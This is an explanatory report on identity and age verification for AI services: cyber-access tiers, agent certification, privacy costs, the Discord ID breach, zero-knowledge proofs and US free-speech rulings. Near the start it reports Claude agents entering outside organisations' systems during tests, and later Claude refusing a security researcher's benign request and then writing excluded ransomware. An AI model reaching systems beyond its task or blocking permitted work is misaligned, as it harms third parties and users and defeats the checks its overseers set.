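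The people who ran the tests had permission to run them, and none wanted to attack a stranger. They would have passed any identity check, so requiring a physical security key would have made no difference.

Human error played a part, since a properly isolated test would have kept the models away from other people's systems. A licence can help prevent such errors if it regulates the workplace as well as the worker, as a pub's licence covers the building as well as the landlord. Anthropic's Red Team tier already requires organisations to control which outside networks their machines can reach. This is the tier's requirement most likely to prevent a repeat, although it has nothing to do with anyone's identity.

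The agent's conduct needs a test separate from verifying the user. A certifier would check whether the agent stops when it reaches a system outside its task and asks for guidance when what it sees contradicts what it has been told. Governments similarly test drivers and set safety standards for cars.

Certifying an agent is harder than certifying a car. Examiners can test an agent in only a small share of the situations it will face, and good behaviour in those may not carry over to the rest. The test can also be dangerous, as it was for the organisations whose systems Claude entered, so examiners have to secure it before they start.

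An agent that can break into computer systems should have both a verified user and a certificate, because a malicious user and a reckless agent can each do serious harm without the other. A shopper doesn't need a licence to use an agent that buys groceries, but the company providing it should test it, cap its spending and have it ask before doing anything costly that it can't undo.

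## What do access checks cost the people who use AI?

Most people who go through an access check would never have misused the feature it restricts. An adult with a passport and a recent phone usually loses a few minutes and some privacy. Someone without documents may be unable to use the feature at all, and a teenager may lose the only place where they felt able to ask a question. A restriction is justified only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh these losses.

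### What adults give up

Transformer points out that a website that checks a driving licence, unlike a bouncer who glances at one, can keep a copy and link it to whatever the person does there. With a chatbot, that could include questions about an illness, a failing marriage or a crime. Lawyers and police already use records of people's online behaviour, and a verified identity makes it harder to deny that an account is yours.

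Justice Elena Kagan dissented in 2025 from a Supreme Court ruling that allowed age checks on pornography sites. She warned that a website operator might sell the information users provide, or "might be hacked or subpoenaed" (quoted in The 19th, 2025).

How much anonymity people lose depends on how much they had. An age check takes little more from a subscriber who already pays by card under their own name, but it takes a lot from a woman who uses a free chatbot without an account because she doesn't want her husband to know what she asks.

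People have good reason to worry about their documents, and some will respond to an access check by not asking their questions. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with chatbots. A company could compare how often adults raise health, sex or legal trouble before and after a check begins, in a state with a new law and a state without one. But it would have to sort private conversations by topic, which is part of what people fear.

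### The Discord breach

In September 2025, someone broke into a customer service system used by Discord, a chat platform. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) blames the breach on a contractor, 5CA, and says the intruder wanted a ransom. The breach may have exposed photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. The contractor had been using the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

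Discord said 70,000 users had IDs exposed in a data breach, while the hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The hackers wanted a ransom, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Discord had a reason to understate the number, but it could at least examine the accounts.

The breach hurt people who had disputed a decision about their age. Any adults among them had been mistaken for children, then had their licences exposed because they tried to correct the mistake. Unlike a stolen password, the date of birth on a licence can't be changed. People whose ages the software often misjudges from their faces have to appeal more often, so they run more of this risk.

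### What deletion can prevent

Deletion rules limit how many documents a thief can find. If a service receives the same number of documents every day, then

documents exposed = documents per day × (days kept + days the intruder stays)

Suppose a service receives 10,000 documents a day and an intruder has access for two days, about as long as Discord's intruder did. The intruder can copy 3.67 million documents if the service keeps them for a year, or 90,000 if it keeps them for a week, as OpenAI's contractor Persona may. Even if the service deletes each document right after the check, the intruder can copy the 20,000 that arrive during the break-in.

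Deletion protects users only if it covers every copy of their documents. A company can in good faith delete the documents from its main age check while a contractor keeps others for appeals. An auditor should therefore examine the help desk and the backups as well as the age-check system. Deleting the company's copies also doesn't remove information it has already passed on, such as an estimated age.

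### Proving age without showing a birthday

A **zero-knowledge proof** is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For age, it could work like this:

1. An office that already knows the person's date of birth, such as a licensing authority, puts a digitally signed credential on their phone.
2. A website asks whether the person is over 18.
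3. The phone calculates a proof that the authority signed a date of birth early enough to qualify. It sends the proof but not the date, the name or the credential.
4. The website checks the proof against the authority's public key.

The website never receives a passport photo, so a thief can't steal one from it. If the system is designed well, the operators of two websites can't tell that the same person visited both.

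The proof doesn't make the user anonymous in other ways. Alexis Hancock of the digital rights group EFF told Transformer that companies can easily combine other signals into a profile. A chatbot company may have the user's email address, payment card and months of conversation. Hancock also asked what would stop a verifier from recording that someone who was under 18 last week is over 18 now. That change reveals the person's birthday to within a week.

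The proof also can't show who is holding the phone, so a younger brother can borrow it. Strong privacy makes this harder to police, because a website that can't link one proof to another may not detect that 50 teenagers have used the same adult's phone to pass the check. Someone without identity documents may be unable to get the credential.

Ambrose would exempt adults from the check. Parents could set a "child flag" on a child's device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to look for the flag and block that content if they found it. Like other parental controls, the flag doesn't protect children whose parents don't use it. Protecting adults' privacy justifies that gap where the risk is mild, but not for sexual role-play.

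### People who cannot complete the check

Transformer reports that 2.6 million Americans have no government ID, so a document check shuts them out. Some of the 34.5 million with out-of-date ID might also fail, depending on what is wrong with it. An old address doesn't matter when the check is only for a date of birth, but an expired licence or a former surname might.

An ordinary chatbot company can offer these people a facial age estimate instead. Verified-access programmes for cybersecurity are stricter. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI's process includes a government ID check and signals such as device health. Members without the required security key can still use ChatGPT with the standard limits.

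Each of Daybreak's entry rules excludes some people, and the losses add up. Suppose 95% of independent security researchers have an acceptable document, 85% live in a supported region and 70% can afford the plan and the keys. If these were unrelated, the share who could apply would be

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.70 ≈ 57%

These percentages are invented. The real share would probably be higher because the same people often face several of the obstacles, and this overlap would concentrate the exclusion among people in poorer countries. With a plan at $20 a month and two keys for $60, the first year would cost $300. A consultant in London could easily afford that, but a student in a poor country might not be able to.

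The key is still worth requiring because it protects against theft. OpenAI could remove most of the price barrier by giving keys and free plans to maintainers of widely used open-source software. Excluding these maintainers also hurts the public, because they are the ones who have to repair the flaws.

The loss is smaller for routine work. Anthropic tells developers they don't need its verification programme to review code, fix known problems or sort security alerts. But because Anthropic offers individuals only its lowest tier, a skilled freelancer who tests clients' defences can't get the tier designed for that job.

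### Refusals without reasons

In April 2026, Claude blocked a request from Graham Helton, a security specialist, for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how he applied for verification and was approved a few days later. The approval excluded writing ransomware, but Claude then wrote some anyway. Although this was one user's experience with an early version of the verification programme, it shows how a check can inconvenience an honest user without preventing what it was meant to prevent.

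Helton got an answer within days. Reliable figures on refusals are hard to find, so it is unclear how many honest researchers these programmes turn away. Someone refused without a reason can't tell whether the problem was a blurred passport photo, their country or something in their history. The company may also have made a mistake, as when OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed users, who then had to reapply.

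The companies have a serious argument for keeping their checks secret. If a criminal learns that a new email address caused the refusal, they will use an old one next time. Banks face a similar problem, and Helton compares the AI programmes to the "know your customer" rules under which banks verify identities and watch for unusual activity. American banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them as suspicious.

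This argument justifies hiding the signals a company uses to detect fraud, but not hiding every reason for a refusal. A company can safely tell an applicant that it couldn't read their document, doesn't serve their country or needs a fuller description of their work. If it suspects a crime, it can withhold the details and still let a second employee review the decision. A few criminals might learn something from the broader reasons, but many more honest applicants could correct a simple mistake.

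### What minors lose

Minors can lose more than adults from a restriction, because adults can usually pass a check, while a 15-year-old has to wait until they are old enough. How much they lose depends largely on whether the company removes one feature or the whole product. A student whose chatbot stops professing affection can still get help with algebra. But a broadly drafted law can also restrict study tools, as the technology trade group CCIA (2026) and the Business Council both warned about New York's bill.

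Health is a harder case. Ambrose cites a 2025 Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, and argues that chatbots could help where there are too few professionals. Ambrose also warns that companies facing vague duties may block useful material on suicide, eating disorders and sexuality. A boy who thinks he might be gay may have nobody safe to ask at home. Requiring a parent's permission could be worse for him than a ban, because asking may reveal why he wants access.

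But teenagers who confided in chatbots have died, and testers found failures in ChatGPT's version for teens. A chatbot can answer most sensitive questions well and still be dangerous to a child in crisis. The best response is a restricted version that keeps information and crisis support but removes romance and flattery.

Companies may shut minors out instead of building a more restricted version for them. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the American technology policy group Public Knowledge, objects that the GUARD Act would let companies treat adults as before as long as they kept children out. California's governor vetoed a 2025 bill partly because he feared that it would stop minors from using AI at all. Character.AI gave teenagers a separate, more restrictive model before it shut them out. Public Knowledge prefers the separate model, which is the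 better option if the safeguards work.

Meta has also barred minors from its chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Ambrose describes Meta's rule as narrower, saying it applies to AI characters and lets parents approve access.

Whether a company keeps its teenage users depends partly on how many it has. Suppose that each year, meeting the rules for minors costs a company $500,000 and each teenage user brings in $10. A service with 20,000 teenagers earns $200,000 from them and would do better to exclude them, while one with two million earns $20 million and would keep them. The numbers are hypothetical, but they suggest that strict rules could leave teenagers with a choice of a few very large companies.

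### Do the costs favour large companies?

Fixed costs give large companies an advantage with adults too. If *F* is the yearly cost of lawyers, engineers and audits, *N* the number of users and *v* the price of checking one person, then

cost per user = *F* ÷ *N* + *v*

If *F* is $500,000 and *v* is 50 cents, a service with 10,000 users pays $50.50 per user, while one with ten million pays 55 cents.

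Estimates of what chatbot age laws cost are hard to find, even from the trade groups that call the burden heavy. The Business Council warned that small education companies and non-profits faced "unquantifiable" exposure to lawsuits, but much of that worry concerned a right for users to sue, which New York's lawmakers later dropped. The penalties are easier to count. Under the Texas law on pornography sites, a company can owe up to $10,000 for each day it breaks the rules and up to $250,000 more if minors get in. A year of violations could cost $3.9 million, which is enough to close a small company but a small sum next to the $500 billion that OpenAI was worth in 2025, according to Public Knowledge.

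Companies that sell age checks also have a stake in the rules. NetChoice, a trade group that sues to block such laws, complains that New York's attorney general quoted age-check vendors praising the state's rules as workable. NetChoice has a stake too, but its complaint is fair, and independent testers would be better judges of whether the checks work.

Exempting small companies would protect competition but could also exempt the companion apps with the weakest safeguards. A shared check is better, because if a phone can confirm its owner's age, a two-person company doesn't have to buy or build its own system. But every chatbot company would then depend on Apple and Google, which compete with many of these companies by selling chatbots or including chatbots on their phones.

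### Why the Supreme Court allowed age checks for pornography

American age laws also have to survive the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts apply one of three standards:

| Standard | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets protected speech because of its content | It is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest |
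| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens protected speech only incidentally | It serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary |
| Rational basis | The law restricts only unprotected speech | Some conceivable reason supports it |

The standard of review a court applies often decides the case. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny to a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages and blocked it, partly because parents could install filters instead. Six U.S. Supreme Court justices applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding standard, and upheld the law in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

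Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, started from an older rule that states may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to see it. He reasoned that this power includes the ordinary means of excluding minors, such as asking for proof of age. Adults have no right to avoid that check, he concluded, so the law burdens their access to the material only incidentally, and Texas did not have to show that filters would work less well.

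Thomas supported this by listing age checks that Americans already accept, including those for alcohol, tobacco, fireworks, handgun licences and some medicines sold by pharmacists. The comparison is reasonable for the purpose of the check but weaker for privacy, because a liquor store doesn't usually keep a copy of the customer's licence with a record of what they bought.

### Flattery is not obscenity

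The majority's argument depends on minors having no right to the material. Flattery and simulated friendship are not obscene, so a court that treats a chatbot's replies as protected speech would probably find that minors have some right to receive them. A law against those replies would then restrict speech directly, and the court would likely apply strict scrutiny. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to treat violence as it treats sex.

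New York's law looks vulnerable on these grounds because it requires a check before a chatbot may offer an opinion or an emotional appeal, which burdens adults' access to much more than sexual material. Its rule on explicit content is easier to defend. Public Knowledge opposes broad age limits on chatbots but thinks limits on erotic ones are probably allowed under the *Paxton* ruling.

States can argue that a chatbot's replies are the output of a product and not speech. Character.AI argued the opposite when families sued it, saying that the First Amendment barred all their claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to hold that the replies were speech. The company settled suits in January 2026, so a higher court is unlikely to decide the question in that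 case. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the government has no more right to regulate chatbot speech for seeming misleading or harmful than it has to regulate other expression for the same reason.

States can also regulate a chatbot's design instead of its words. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025), California defends its limits on personalised social media feeds for minors as rules about addictive features, and had won a preliminary ruling before Meta, Google and TikTok sued again. By the same reasoning, limits on push notifications or hours of use should be easier to defend than a ban on praise. Limits on memory fall somewhere in between, because switching it off changes what the chatbot can talk about.

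### The rulings of 2026

Courts don't yet seem to have ruled on an age law written for chatbots. The closest case concerns a Texas law requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in it. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect.

In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce its age verification law for app stores while the case continues. The court reasoned in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny at most. ITIF's *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) called this reasoning "demonstrably wrong" because app stores give people access to large amounts of noncommercial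 speech. In July the Supreme Court declined to block the law, as ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reports. Neither order decides whether the law is constitutional.

Judges also disagree about social media laws. In the same month as the Fifth Circuit's order, the Sixth Circuit ruled in favor of Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis attribute that decision to a moral panic. Also in June, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The Supreme Court had let Mississippi enforce a similar law in 2025, although Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social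 Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought it was probably unconstitutional.

If the Fifth Circuit's reasoning stands, states could require an age check when someone downloads a chatbot, because the download is a transaction. That reasoning would give less support to rules about what the chatbot says afterwards, since a conversation about a dead parent or a maths problem doesn't propose a sale.
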